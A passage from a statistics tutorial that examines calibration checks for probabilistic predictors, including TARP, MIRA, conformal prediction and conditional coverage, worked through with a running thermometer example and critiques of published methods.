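An overconfident predictor's HPD curve lies below the diagonal at every level, but its TARP curve often crosses the diagonal. When the reference point is far away, the edge of the ball cuts through the prediction in an almost straight line. If the prediction is too narrow, the truth often lies well outside it, either on the near side, where f is close to 0, or on the far side, where f is close to 1. The curve then starts above the diagonal and ends below it. If the prediction is too wide, the truth tends to lie near its centre, where f is close to 0.5, so the curve starts below the diagonal and ends above it. Lemos and colleagues give this explanation in an appendix, but the labels on their illustration are swapped.

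The table shows the coverage for NARROW, whose standard deviation is half what it should be:

| Stated level | HPD regions | TARP, distant reference points | TARP, reference points from the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 26% | 18% |
| 50% | 26% | 50% | 44% |
| 90% | 59% | 74% | 71% |

If a predictor's standard deviation is twice the correct value, TARP with distant reference points gives coverage of 0.5%, 50% and 99.5% at the 10%, 50% and 90% levels. HPD regions give 20%, 82% and 99.9% at the same levels.

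*A Simulation Based Inference Approach to Modelling of Type Ia Supernova Populations* (Popovic, Grayling and colleagues, 2026) applies the HPD reading to TARP, interpreting a curve below the diagonal as overconfidence and a curve above it as underconfidence. sbi's *How to run TARP* gives the same rule. NARROW is overconfident, and its curve lies below the diagonal at the 90% level, as the rule predicts, but above it at the 10% level, where the rule would wrongly indicate underconfidence.

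The rule works better with many loosely measured parameters. The main supernova model has 14 parameters, which we can imitate by having NARROW predict 14 independent copies of the thermometer problem, with reference points drawn from the prior. The truth is then too far from the predicted centre in many directions at once, most of them at right angles to the line towards the reference point. Errors at right angles always add to the distance, so the truth tends to be farther from the reference point than the draws are. Coverage is roughly 8%, 22% and 46% at the three levels, and the curve is below the diagonal throughout. If the data determined the parameters much more precisely, the curve would cross the diagonal again.

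The direction in which a TARP curve departs from the diagonal is therefore ambiguous unless we know how wide the predictions are compared with their distance from the reference points. This doesn't affect the main conclusion of Popovic and colleagues, because their curve, based on 200 simulations with 4,000 draws each, follows the diagonal closely. They also ran SBC on each parameter, which is a safer way to tell overconfidence from underconfidence.

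Bias adds to the ambiguity. When all the reference points are far away on one side, SHIFTED gives the same slope as its PIT histogram. When half are on each side, the slopes combine into a shallow U, with coverage of 13% at the 10% level and 87% at the 90% level, so the biased predictor looks slightly overconfident. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Cosmology with Scale-Dependent Normalizing Flows* (Akhmetzhanova, Cuesta-Lazaro and Mishra-Sharma, 2025) shows the same resemblance in simulated one-parameter examples.

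Some researchers reduce the curve to one number. *Inverse Problems Conditioned on Observation Ensembles* (2026) uses the average absolute gap between the curve and the diagonal. For NARROW, the average gap is 0.20 on an HPD plot and 0.10 on a TARP plot with distant reference points, so values from the two plots are not comparable. Akhmetzhanova and colleagues use the area between the curve and the diagonal. For predictors that look underconfident, however, they let areas above and below the diagonal cancel, to avoid penalising underconfidence too heavily. With distant reference points, these two areas are equal for a predictor with the right centre and twice the right width, so this measure is zero.

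### Choosing the reference points

Lemos and colleagues first tested TARP on normal predictions whose errors they controlled. They drew true values uniformly between −5 and 5 and gave each prediction a random standard deviation between about 0.007 and 0.37. When the predictions were correct, even with up to 1,000 parameters, the TARP curve followed the diagonal. When the variance of the errors was half or twice the stated variance, the curve bent in the ways described above.

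They then tested the biased predictor whose HPD coverage is perfect by construction, and TARP detected it. We can work out why in the one-parameter version. The predictor places its centre too close to zero, so the truth is always farther than the predicted median from a reference point at zero. Coverage is then zero at every level up to 50%. With reference points spread uniformly over the range, and predictions narrow compared with it, the coverage at level c is c², or 25% at the 50% level. But if the reference point is at either end of the range, ranking answers by their distance from it orders them from low to high or from high to low, as the PIT does, and the curve is exactly the diagonal.

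Lemos and colleagues repeated the four tests with uniform, normal and fixed reference points. The choice affected the results only for the biased predictor, and every choice revealed the bias. They concluded that the method is robust to the choice, with one exception.

The exception is a predictor that returns the prior. In one example, the prior was N(0, 1) and there were 50 measurements with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, so the exact prediction was far narrower than the prior. Over 500 simulations, the prior passed both the HPD check and TARP with reference points drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. When each reference point was instead the sum of that uniform number and the first measurement, the TARP curve moved well away from the diagonal. It moved less when only a tenth of the first measurement was added.

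The first result had to occur because, if r doesn't depend on x, the distance from r depends only on the parameter, and SBC with such a test quantity can never detect PRIOR-ONLY. *GenSBI* (Amerio, 2026) warns that a predictor returning the prior can pass SBC and offers TARP as a complementary check, but TARP can detect such a predictor only if the reference points depend on the input.

In the running example, the obvious choice is r = x. The likelihood falls as θ moves away from the reading, so ranking by distance from the reading is the same as ranking by likelihood in reverse order. TARP therefore detects PRIOR-ONLY exactly as well as SBC with the likelihood does. The truth is closer to the reading than a draw is in 69.6% of cases. On the TARP plot, coverage is 24% at the 10% level, 78% at 50% and 99% at 90%.

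Like the likelihood, this choice barely detects SHIFTED. A distant reference point detects it much more easily because it ranks answers by θ itself. Plotting a curve for each of several rules is therefore useful.

The rule for choosing r should use x directly, not only through the predictor's own output. If we put the reference point at the centre of each prediction, PRIOR-ONLY always gets r = 0 and passes. Using x directly is easy with a thermometer, whose readings are on the same scale as the temperature. With an image as input, we would first need a rough estimate of the parameters, perhaps from a simple regression fitted separately.

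Pooling over reference points can also hide errors in the predicted correlation. With a distant reference point along the line y₁ = y₂, TARP ranks pairs by their sum, which varies more than predicted, and coverage at the 10% level is 17%. With a distant point in the perpendicular direction, it ranks them by their difference, which varies less than predicted, and coverage is 0.2%. If the reference points are spread equally in all directions, these errors largely cancel. Coverage is then 9% at the 10% level, 22% at the 25% level and 50% at the 50% level, a discrepancy that would take many simulations to detect. A reference point at the centre of the prediction gives the HPD result, which is 58% at the 50% level. Lemos and colleagues tested correlated parameters and found the same curves as before, but they included the correlations in both the truths and the predictions, so they did not test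 whether TARP detects missing correlations.

The most realistic experiment in the TARP paper was one where HPD coverage could not be used. The task was to reconstruct a 256-pixel image of a distant galaxy from a noisy 1,024-pixel image distorted by the gravity of a nearer galaxy. A normal prior fitted to galaxy images made it possible to sample the exact posterior. The experiment compared this exact sampler with one that approximated the likelihood at intermediate steps, as diffusion models normally have to do. Over 500 simulations with 1,000 draws each, the exact sampler's curve followed the diagonal, while the approximate sampler's curve departed from it in the same way as the biased predictor's. This is good evidence that TARP can find subtle errors in high dimensions. However, the reference points came from the prior, so a sampler that ignored the image and returned the prior would also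 have passed.

The sbi guide sensibly recommends interpreting TARP like SBC and adding posterior predictive checks, because TARP's full power depends on reference points that vary with x. Under this interpretation, a pass means the predictor is calibrated on average for the distances tested.

### Distance and scale

TARP also depends on how we measure distance. Lemos and colleagues rescaled every parameter to run from 0 to 1 and used Euclidean distance. Adding up the absolute differences instead gave almost the same curves.

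Rescaling y₁ and y₂ matters more than the choice of distance formula. If we record y₂ in units that make its values 100 times larger than those of y₁, the distance depends almost entirely on y₂. TARP then checks y₂ alone, so WRONG CORRELATION passes whichever reference points we use.

Scaling by the prior range removes the effect of units, but a similar problem remains if the data determine some parameters far better than others. Suppose that, after rescaling, the predicted standard deviation is 0.3 for one parameter and 0.003 for another. If the reference point is equally far away in both, the second parameter contributes a ten-thousandth of the variance in distance, so even a large relative error in that parameter would have little effect on f. Dividing each parameter by its typical predicted standard deviation would give the two equal weight. As with the scale for HPD regions, we should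 fix this choice before looking at the results.

### MIRA: a single score

Sharief and colleagues, who include three of TARP's four inventors, developed MIRA (Mass In Random Areas) because TARP curves are hard to use for ranking several models. MIRA also uses balls around a reference point, but the ball reaches to a randomly chosen draw from the prediction instead of to the truth. Let n be the number of the other N draws that fall inside. The score for that ball is

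(n + 1)/(N + 2) if the truth is inside, and (N − n + 1)/(N + 2) if it is outside.

This is the probability of the result that occurred if the predictor is exact. MIRA is the average of this probability over many cases, usually with 100 balls per case.

With many draws, the share K of the predicted probability inside the ball is uniform between 0 and 1, because a draw sets the edge of the ball. For an exact predictor, the truth falls inside with probability K, so the expected score is K² + (1 − K)², which averages 2/3 over all K. With N draws, the average is (2N + 3)/(3(N + 2)), or 0.662 for 64 draws. Sharief and colleagues give the uncertainty for L cases as √(1/(18L)), which is 0.007 for 1,000 cases.

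The score is a summary of the same f that TARP uses. The truth is inside the ball whenever K is greater than f, so the expected score given f is the integral of K from f to 1 plus the integral of 1 − K from 0 to f. This equals ½ + f(1 − f), and therefore

MIRA = ½ + average of f(1 − f).

The score is at least 1/2, as Sharief and colleagues prove, because f(1 − f) is never negative. It approaches 1/2 when f is always near 0 or 1, and reaches its maximum of 3/4 when f is always 0.5.

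The formula also shows why a score of 2/3 is necessary but not sufficient for an exact predictor. A score of 2/3 requires only that f(1 − f) average 1/6, which is true of many distributions of f besides the uniform one. SHIFTED widened by 12% scores almost exactly 2/3 with distant reference points, although it is still biased. The one-parameter predictor with the hidden bias also scores 2/3 if its predictions are narrow, even though its TARP curve is far from the diagonal.

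Sharief and colleagues describe a stricter version that uses only the balls containing the truth and compares the whole distribution of their scores with the expected distribution. It needs more simulations, and passing it shows that f is uniform. But f is also uniform for PRIOR-ONLY when the reference points do not depend on x.

They tested the score on two-parameter versions of the normal examples, with 1,000 cases and 500 draws for each:

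| Predictor | MIRA |
|---|---|
| Correct | 0.668 |
| Overconfident (true variance three times the stated one) | 0.614 |
| Underconfident (true variance half the stated one) | 0.694 |
| Biased, with random errors added | 0.545 |

For distant reference points, the formula above gives 0.615 and 0.696 for the second and third rows, which agrees with the results. Sharief and colleagues interpret scores below 2/3 as a sign of overconfidence and scores above it as a sign of underconfidence, but the last row shows that bias can also lower the score.

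A predictor that returns the prior can be even more misleading. In their version of that test, it scored 0.667 with random reference points and 0.541 with reference points close to the measurement. The measurement was so accurate that the truth was nearly always closer to it than the draws were, which made f close to 0. The low score correctly indicates a fault, but the predictions were much too wide rather than overconfident.

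MIRA is more useful for comparing models. In one experiment, Sharief and colleagues simulated 100 distorted galaxy images and inferred 13 parameters under four physical models, one of them correct. The correct model scored closest to 2/3. A model with a simplified lens but the right number of light sources came next, ahead of both models with too few sources. Sharief and colleagues could also identify the correct model from the TARP curves, but found the others difficult to rank.

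Some of their other evidence is weaker. They reconstructed galaxy images of 12,288 values under four combinations of prior and noise level, using only 16 true images and 64 draws for each. The correct combination scored 0.648 and the one with only the noise level wrong scored 0.577, but the uncertainties were 0.06 and 0.07. The two combinations with the wrong prior scored 0.526 and 0.503. The ranking also depended on the distance measure. With four common measures, the correct combination ranked first and the one with only the noise level wrong ranked second, but with Chebyshev distance, the largest difference in any single pixel value, the one with only the noise level wrong ranked last.

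Another experiment is hard to interpret. Sharief and colleagues rotated two-parameter posteriors by 40 degrees about their peaks. The prior and the noise in this problem have the same variance in every direction, so the exact posterior is a circular normal distribution, and rotating it about its peak leaves it unchanged. The MIRA score should therefore have stayed at 2/3, but they reported that MIRA detected the rotation, with a score of 0.695 ± 0.015, while three standard measures of the difference between distributions stayed near their calibrated values.

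## Conformal prediction: coverage guaranteed for any model

The PIT, HPD coverage, SBC and TARP compare the truth with the predictor's own distribution, so a bad predictor can fail them. Conformal prediction instead uses the size of the predictor's errors on other cases to decide how large a region to report for a new case. The region contains the truth at a rate we choose in advance, however bad the predictor is.

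### The procedure

Split conformal prediction, the most common version, needs n calibration cases with known answers that were not used to train the predictor.

1. Choose a nonconformity score s(x, y), which is larger the worse the answer y fits the prediction for x. A simple choice is the residual score, the distance from y to the centre of the prediction.
2. Compute the score of the true answer in each calibration case.
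3. Choose the coverage we want, 1 − α. Let k be (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number.
4. Sort the n scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold.
5. For a new input x, report the set of all answers y whose score is at or below the threshold.

For 90% coverage with 99 calibration cases, k is 90. Suppose the 90th smallest residual is 1.2. For a thermometer reading of 2, the exact predictor in our running example is centred on 1, so the reported interval is −0.2 to 2.2. If k is larger than n, the threshold is infinite and the set contains every possible answer. A finite interval therefore needs at least 9 calibration cases for 90% coverage and at least 99 for 99% coverage.

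### Why the guarantee holds for any model

The proof assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the n + 1 cases is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) points out that draws without replacement from a finite pool are also exchangeable, although they are not independent.

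We fixed the score function before looking at the calibration cases, so the n calibration scores and the new case's score are exchangeable too. If no two scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. The new answer is in the reported set exactly when fewer than k calibration scores are below its own score, which means that its rank is at most k. Therefore

P(the set contains the truth) = k/(n + 1).

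Because we rounded up, k is at least (n + 1)(1 − α) and less than (n + 1)(1 − α) + 1. Dividing by n + 1 gives

1 − α ≤ P(the set contains the truth) < 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

Tied scores can only raise the coverage, so the lower bound still holds, but the upper bound may fail. In the extreme case, a score that gives every answer the same value produces a set that contains every possible answer.

The proof doesn't assume that the predictor is good. Suppose a predictor for the running example always reports a temperature 100 degrees above normal. With many calibration cases, the 90% threshold for its residuals is 101.28, so the conformal interval always runs from 1.28 degrees below normal to 201.28 degrees above. This interval contains the true temperature in 90% of cases, even though it is too wide to be useful.

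The calibration cases must be separate from the training cases because a predictor usually fits its training data better than new data, so scores from the training cases would make the threshold too small. Full conformal prediction avoids setting cases aside. For each candidate answer y, it adds the pair (x, y) to the data, refits the predictor on all n + 1 cases and keeps y unless its score is among the largest. The same argument applies because the fit treats all n + 1 cases alike, but the method must refit the predictor for every candidate.

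### The coverage of one calibration set

The guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets we might have drawn. In practice we draw one, and our coverage may be somewhat above or below 90% for as long as we use its threshold.

If the cases are independent and the scores continuous, the coverage varies according to a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution, which has mean k/(n + 1). To derive this, let G be the cumulative distribution function of the scores, so that a threshold q gives coverage G(q). By the PIT argument, G turns the n calibration scores into n independent uniform values. The coverage is the k-th smallest of these, which has the stated Beta distribution.

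For 90% coverage with n = 1,000, k is 901 and coverage follows a Beta(901, 100) distribution, with a mean of 90.0% and a standard deviation of 0.95 percentage points. With n = 100, the standard deviation is 3.0 points. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes 1,000 calibration cases as enough for most purposes, since coverage is then typically between 88% and 92%.

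Measuring coverage on a finite number of test cases adds further variation. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) shows that the number of covered test cases has a beta-binomial distribution, which is a binomial whose success probability is drawn from a Beta distribution. With a 90% target, 1,000 calibration cases and 1,000 test cases, the observed coverage has a standard deviation of 1.3 points, so a result of 88% would not be surprising.

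### Why the adjusted coverage does not test the model

If a model's conformal intervals contain the truth in 90.2% of test cases, we learn that the code probably works and that the test cases resemble the calibration cases. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend measuring coverage to check the implementation. They repeatedly shuffle the available cases into new calibration and test sets, and treat a larger deviation from the expected coverage than chance allows as a sign of a bug.

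The faulty predictors in the running example illustrate the problem. The table uses the residual score and assumes a large calibration set:

| Predictor | Coverage of stated 90% interval | Coverage after adjustment | Width before | Width after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 90% | 90% | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| NARROW | 59% | 90% | 1.16 | 2.33 |
| SHIFTED | 86% | 90% | 2.33 | 2.60 |
| PRIOR-ONLY | 90% | 90% | 3.29 | 3.29 |

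The adjusted coverage is the same for all four, so evidence about the predictor has to come from the size of the sets or how far the adjustment moved them.

Comparing interval widths with those of the exact predictor shows that PRIOR-ONLY is uninformative and that SHIFTED's bias makes its intervals 12% wider than necessary. Without that comparison, a width of 3.29 could equally mean that the problem is hard. Width also doesn't distinguish NARROW from the exact predictor, because the residual score uses only the centre of the prediction and NARROW's centre is right.

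Measuring how far the adjustment moved the sets requires a score that uses the predictor's stated probabilities. One such score is the HPD level, the share of predicted probability that has a higher density than y. Without adjustment, the threshold for a 90% set would be 0.90. With many calibration cases, the conformal threshold is the stated level whose HPD regions actually have 90% coverage, which is 0.999 for NARROW and 0.93 for SHIFTED, as in the simple repair described earlier.

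The threshold therefore contains the same information as an HPD coverage check. It equals 0.90 exactly when the predictor's 90% HPD regions already have the right coverage. Computing the threshold for every target from 0 to 100% gives the HPD coverage curve with its axes swapped. PRIOR-ONLY passes the HPD check, and its threshold stays at 0.90 for the same reason.

WRONG CORRELATION shows why we need both the threshold and the size. Its 90% discs cover 88% of the true pairs, so the threshold moves only from 0.90 to 0.92. The slightly larger disc has the correct coverage, but its area is 16.0, almost twice the 8.7 of the exact predictor's 90% ellipse.

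Baattrup and colleagues nevertheless include conformal coverage curves in their protocol for comparing models, because the conformal version has a finite-sample guarantee and applies to different families of models. But the guarantee makes the curve follow the diagonal for every model, apart from chance variation, so the small calibration errors in their z² experiment are weak evidence about the models' own probabilities. They also suggest ranking calibrated models by the mean width of their prediction sets, which is more useful because width depends on the model.

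### Choosing the score

Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the most important decision in conformal prediction. The score does not affect the coverage guarantee, but it determines the shape of the prediction sets and which inputs get large ones.

The residual score gives every input an interval of the same width. Dividing the residual by the predicted standard deviation makes the width proportional to it. This works well only if the standard deviation indicates the tails well, so Angelopoulos and Bates prefer quantiles.

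In 2019, Romano, Patterson and Candès introduced conformalized quantile regression, which uses a quantile-based score. For 90% coverage, the predictor estimates the 5% and 95% quantiles. The score is the distance from y to the nearer quantile, positive if y is outside the interval between them and negative if it is inside. The method then moves both ends outwards by the threshold. In the running example, the threshold is 0.58 for NARROW and 0.14 for SHIFTED. For a predictor with twice the right standard deviation it is −1.16, so the interval shrinks.

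If the score is the negative logarithm of the predicted density, the set contains every answer whose density exceeds a cutoff that is the same for all inputs. HPD-split, which Izbicki, Shimizu and Stern proposed in 2022, uses the HPD level as the score instead, so the density cutoff can differ between inputs. The PIT centrality score, |2F(y|x) − 1|, measures how far the answer is from the predicted median in probability. It adjusts the level of the central interval as HPD-split adjusts the level of the HPD region.

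To compare these scores, suppose half the cases are easy, with a true standard deviation of 1, and half are hard, with a standard deviation of 3. All the distributions are normal and the predictor is exact. For 90% coverage overall, the sets are as follows:

| Score | Width, easy | Width, hard | Average width | Coverage, easy | Coverage, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | 7.69 | 7.69 | 7.69 | nearly 100% | 80% |
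| Negative log density | 4.09 | 8.45 | 6.27 | 96% | 84% |
| Scaled residual, quantile-based, HPD-split or PIT centrality | 3.29 | 9.87 | 6.58 | 90% | 90% |

The density score gives the smallest sets on average because it includes only outcomes with high density, but this means it covers the hard cases less often. Angelopoulos and Bates describe the same trade-off for classifiers that assign probabilities to labels. The other four scores have the right coverage for both groups here only because the predictor is exact. Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee useful sets with the right coverage at every input, as the next section explains.

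HPD-split and the density score have an advantage when the prediction has several peaks, because their sets can split into pieces. *Conformal Prediction and Conditional Coverage for Tabular Foundation Models* (Park, Park and Chang, 2026) tests HPD-split on TabPFN and TabICL. These two neural networks predict a distribution for one column of a table from a set of completed rows. On three synthetic problems with two peaks, HPD-split's sets were 15% to 57% shorter than those of two methods that return a single interval. All the methods had coverage close to the 95% target.

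Park and colleagues also compared two ways to use 1,536 labelled cases. One was to train a network on all of them and use its HPD regions unadjusted. The other was to train it on 512 and use the remaining 1,024 for calibration. The second brought coverage closer to 95% on average over nine synthetic problems, even though the network was trained on only a third as much data. In one of these problems, the threshold for 95% coverage would be about 0.968 with unlimited calibration data, so the network's own 95% regions were slightly too small.

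The density score also connects conformal prediction with Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian model predicts a new outcome by averaging over the posterior distribution of its parameters, and its HPD regions have the stated coverage only if the model and prior are right. Deliu and Liseo (2025), in *The Interplay Between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction*, recommend using the density of this averaged prediction as the score. The sets then have guaranteed coverage under any model and prior, though a poor prior makes them larger. Deliu and Liseo also cite a theorem by Hoff that, in full conformal prediction and for a broad class of models, this score gives the smallest expected set size, averaged over the prior, among methods with at least the same coverage at every parameter value.

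Full conformal prediction normally requires refitting the Bayesian model for every candidate answer. Deliu and Liseo describe a way to avoid this by reusing the posterior draws from the original data and weighting each one in proportion to the candidate's likelihood under that draw. Their printed procedure scores every earlier answer at the new case's input, but each answer should be scored at its own input, as in their definition of the score. Otherwise the scores are not exchangeable and the coverage guarantee fails.

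### What a conformal set implies about probabilities

Caprio, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Regions Are Imprecise Highest Density Regions*, prove a link between conformal sets and highest-density regions. They start from the conformal p-value of each candidate y, which is the share of the n + 1 scores at least as large as the candidate's own. The 90% conformal set contains every y whose p-value is above 0.1.

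They then define the upper probability of a set of answers as the largest p-value in it, and collect all the probability distributions that give no set more than its upper probability. An imprecise highest-density region is the smallest set that has at least 90% probability under every distribution in such a collection. By the theorem, this region is the conformal set if the cases are exchangeable and some candidate has a p-value of 1.

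The density in the title is not the predictor's density. With the residual score, a conformal set is one interval even if the predicted density has two separate peaks. The theorem holds for each score separately, so it is no basis for preferring one score to another.

A conformal set gives little information about probabilities. For a reading of 2, the exact predictor with the residual score and many calibration cases gives the interval from −0.16 to 2.16. The interval limits the total probability outside it to 10% but doesn't determine how that probability is divided between the two sides. The lower probability of a temperature above 2.16 is therefore zero and the upper probability is 10%, while the true probability is 5%.

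### Conformal predictive distributions

We can get a whole distribution by using a signed score and applying the ranking argument at every level. If the score is the signed residual, y minus the predicted centre, we do this by adding each of the n calibration errors to the new prediction. These n values divide the line into n + 1 intervals, and each interval contains the true value with probability 1/(n + 1). Vovk and colleagues published the general theory of such conformal predictive systems from 2017 onwards.

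The simplest wind speed forecast in the comparison by Gneiting and colleagues had this form, with 19 past errors. If the errors were exchangeable, the smallest and largest of the 19 values would enclose the outcome with probability 18/20, or 90%. This helps explain why such a crude forecast had 89.2% coverage.

Like the PIT repair, signed residuals completely correct NARROW and SHIFTED in the running example but leave PRIOR-ONLY unchanged.

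CPIT (conformal PIT calibration), the method of Wang and colleagues, applies the same idea to predictors that supply only draws. After correcting the centre and spread of the draws, it computes the randomised PIT values of N calibration cases and defines

R(u) = (1 + number of calibration PIT values at or below u)/(N + 1).

For a new case with PIT value u, R(u) is the rank of u among all N + 1 values, divided by N + 1. If the cases are exchangeable, R(u) is equally likely to be 1/(N + 1), 2/(N + 1) and so on up to 1. CPIT sorts the new case's draws and gives each one a weight equal to the increase in R over its position in the order, rescaled so that the weights sum to 1. The weighted draws can be used to compute probabilities that a 90% interval does not provide, such as the probability of exceeding a flood threshold.

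The theorem applies to R(u), not to the weighted draws, so intervals computed from the draws have only approximately the right coverage. Wang and colleagues get an exact guarantee by adding another conformal step, which uses the PIT centrality score and another set of held-out cases.

They tested CPIT on simulated predictors with known faults, using 1,000 cases for the first correction, 1,000 for the PIT step and 5,000 for testing. The table gives the coverage and average width of 90% intervals for two of the faults. The last row is what an exact predictor's central intervals would achieve:

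| Method | Centre and spread wrong | Normal prediction for a skewed outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted draws | 44%, width 0.37 | 92%, width 0.64 |
| Quantile-based conformal intervals from unadjusted draws | 90%, width 0.97 | 90%, width 0.56 |
| CPIT with the same first correction at every input | 89%, width 0.49 | 89%, width 0.59 |
| Exact predictor | 90%, width 0.49 | 90%, width 0.59 |

In the first column, conformal intervals built from a badly biased predictor reach 90% coverage but are about twice as wide as necessary. Removing the bias first reduces their width to 0.51, so most of CPIT's advantage there comes from the first correction. In the second column, the predicted mean and variance were already right and only the shape was wrong, so the improvement came from the PIT step. It reduced the average error in the coverage of the predicted quantiles from 7.6 to 1.2 percentage points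 and improved the mean CRPS from 0.107 to 0.102.

In a third simulation, the errors in centre and spread varied with the input. A uniform first correction followed by the PIT step gave 88.7% coverage overall, but coverage remained uneven across inputs and the intervals had an average width of 0.77. A correction that varied with the input made coverage nearly even and reduced the average width to 0.58.

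Wang and colleagues also applied CPIT to 3,649 one-day rainfall forecasts from the 50-member ensemble of the European weather centre ECMWF. At four locations in Taiwan, the ensemble's 90% intervals covered 73% to 82% of outcomes. After CPIT with the input-dependent correction, they covered 87% to 90%, and the mean CRPS improved by 1% to 5%.

Coverage at one level can mislead, as a target that summarised the heaviest rainfall across Europe shows. The unadjusted 90% intervals covered 91.0% of outcomes, even though the PIT values were far from uniform. The Cramér–von Mises statistic, which measures their distance from uniformity, was 4.8, compared with an average of about 0.17 for uniform values. CPIT reduced the statistic to between 0.5 and 0.7, depending on the first correction, but the coverage of the 90% intervals fell to between 87% and 90%.

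CPIT is designed to produce a nearly flat PIT histogram, so getting one is not evidence that the original predictor was good. The improvements in CRPS are better evidence that the adjusted forecasts are useful.

### When the cases are not exchangeable

The rainfall experiment split its cases at random between calibration and testing, which makes the two groups exchangeable. A forecaster who calibrates on past years and predicts the next one can't assume exchangeability, because the climate, the instruments or the forecasting model may change. If the errors become 20% larger, intervals calibrated for 90% coverage will cover only 83% of outcomes.

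Inputs can also change while the relation between input and answer stays the same. If most new readings are near 2, for example, the coverage of PRIOR-ONLY's interval will fall from 90% towards 82%, its coverage at a reading of 2. The exact predictor has 90% coverage at every reading, so its coverage would stay the same. A good predictor therefore makes conformal sets more robust to such changes, as well as smaller.

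When the answer is a hidden parameter, the calibration cases usually have to come from a simulator, and the guarantee then applies only to simulated data. If the real thermometer has a noise variance of 4 instead of the simulated 1, as in the SBC example, calibrating on simulated cases leaves the 90% intervals with only 70% coverage. If we could calibrate on real readings with known temperatures, the interval width would increase from 2.33 to 3.68. PRIOR-ONLY's interval is narrower than this, so ignoring the reading would be better than interpreting it with the wrong model.

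*Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) proves a weaker guarantee for dependent data such as time series. Coverage is at least 1 − α minus three error terms. Two account for calibration scores that poorly represent the usual distribution of scores, and the third accounts for a test score whose distribution differs from the usual one. The bound is informative only if all three terms are small, and showing that they are small requires assumptions about the dependence that ordinary conformal prediction does not need.

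Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani, Barber, Candès and Ramdas proposed in 2019, handles a change in the distribution of inputs. It weights each calibration case by how much more common its input is among the new cases than among the old ones, and computes the threshold from the weighted scores. If all new readings are close to 2, calibration cases with similar readings get nearly all the weight, and PRIOR-ONLY's interval widens to between −1.91 and 1.91, which restores 90% coverage. The guarantee holds exactly if we know the weights, but we usually have to estimate them, and errors in the estimates can reduce coverage. The threshold also varies more when it depends on few calibration cases. The method assumes that the distribution of answers for a given input has not changed, so it cannot correct for the noisier thermometer.

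When the data drift gradually, we can give recent calibration cases more weight. Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani showed in 2023 that coverage then falls short of the target by at most a weighted sum of terms, one for each calibration case. Each term measures how much the distribution of the data would change if that case and the new one were swapped. We usually can't calculate these terms, so the result explains why the weighting helps, but we can't use it to calculate the coverage.

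Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, adjusts the target after each outcome. If α is the miss rate we want and αₜ the one we aim for at step t, the rule is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − missₜ),

where missₜ is 1 if the last set missed the truth and 0 otherwise, and γ controls the speed of adjustment. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers the working miss rate by 0.009, which makes the next set larger, and each success raises it by 0.001.

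This rule works for any sequence of outcomes, exchangeable or not. Starting from α₁ = 0.1, the share of misses over T steps differs from 10% by at most 0.91/(0.01·T), which is 9.1 percentage points after 1,000 steps and 0.9 after 10,000. However, the guarantee covers only the long-run share of misses. A forecaster who reported every possible temperature on nine days out of every ten and an empty set on the other day would also have exactly 90% coverage.

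## Calibration for a particular case rather than on average

If prediction regions contain the truth for 99% of one half of a population and 81% of the other half, they contain it for 90% of the whole population. PRIOR-ONLY is almost this uneven. Its 90% intervals contain the true temperature in 97% of cases in the half with readings closest to zero, and in 83% of cases in the other half.

To check calibration for a particular case, we have to decide what to hold fixed. We can hold the input fixed, for instance at a thermometer reading of 2, and ask how often the interval contains the truth among all cases with that reading. We can hold the true parameter fixed, for instance at θ = 2, and ask how often the interval contains it as the noise changes the reading. We can also hold the observed dataset fixed and ask whether an inference algorithm works on it. This is a version of the first question,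 because an observed dataset is also an input, but it needs its own method when every new dataset requires another long MCMC run.

### Why no method can guarantee coverage at every input

Conformal prediction guarantees average coverage for any distribution of the data. Vovk (2012), Lei and Wasserman (2014) and Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani (2021) proved that any method that guarantees coverage at every input, for any distribution, must produce prediction sets with infinite expected size. The result applies to continuous inputs, such as temperature, where we never expect to see exactly the same value twice.

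The proof relies on the data missing some inputs. Suppose a method learns from 1,000 cases and must report a set at the input x₀. Take a neighbourhood of x₀ that contains one input in a million, so that there is a 99.9% chance that none of the 1,000 cases falls in it. Now change every answer in this neighbourhood to the same arbitrary value y₀, and leave everything else as it was. The data will almost certainly be the same, so the method will report the same set. If the method guarantees 90% coverage at every input in every possible world, its set at x₀ must contain y₀ at least 90% of the time in the changed world. It must therefore contain y₀ at least 89.9% of the time in the original world. Since y₀ was arbitrary, the same is true of every possible answer. If the answers can be any real number, the expected length of the set is infinite.

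Laplante (2026), in *A Post-Processing Conformal Prediction Approach for Conditional Coverage via Pivotal Scores*, explains the result in terms of the nonconformity score. For independent cases from one distribution, split conformal prediction has the same coverage at almost every input x, for every level and calibration size, exactly when the score is pivotal, meaning that its distribution does not depend on x. A pivotal score gives equal coverage because the threshold comes from the calibration cases and does not depend on the new input, so the new score is equally likely to fall below it at every x. A score that is pivotal for all possible distributions of the data must be constant, so it cannot be used to distinguish good answers from bad ones.

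Laplante also proves that coverage at x differs from average coverage by at most the largest gap between the score's cumulative distribution at x and its cumulative distribution over all cases. For PRIOR-ONLY with the residual score and a reading of 2, this gap is 19 percentage points. It occurs near the 59% level, where coverage at that reading is only 40%.

We can get a weaker guarantee by choosing a few groups in advance and calibrating each one separately, provided each has enough calibration cases. Doing this for the two halves of the thermometer readings narrows PRIOR-ONLY's interval from ±1.64 to ±1.24 in the half closest to zero and widens it to ±1.91 in the other. Both halves then have 90% coverage, but coverage at a reading of 3 is still only 72%.

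We might instead want 90% coverage in every group that contains at least a tenth of the cases, without naming the groups. Sets with 99% average coverage achieve this, because such a group's miss rate would be at most 10% even if it contained all the misses. Barber and colleagues showed that no method can do much better than this crude solution if the groups can be arbitrary.

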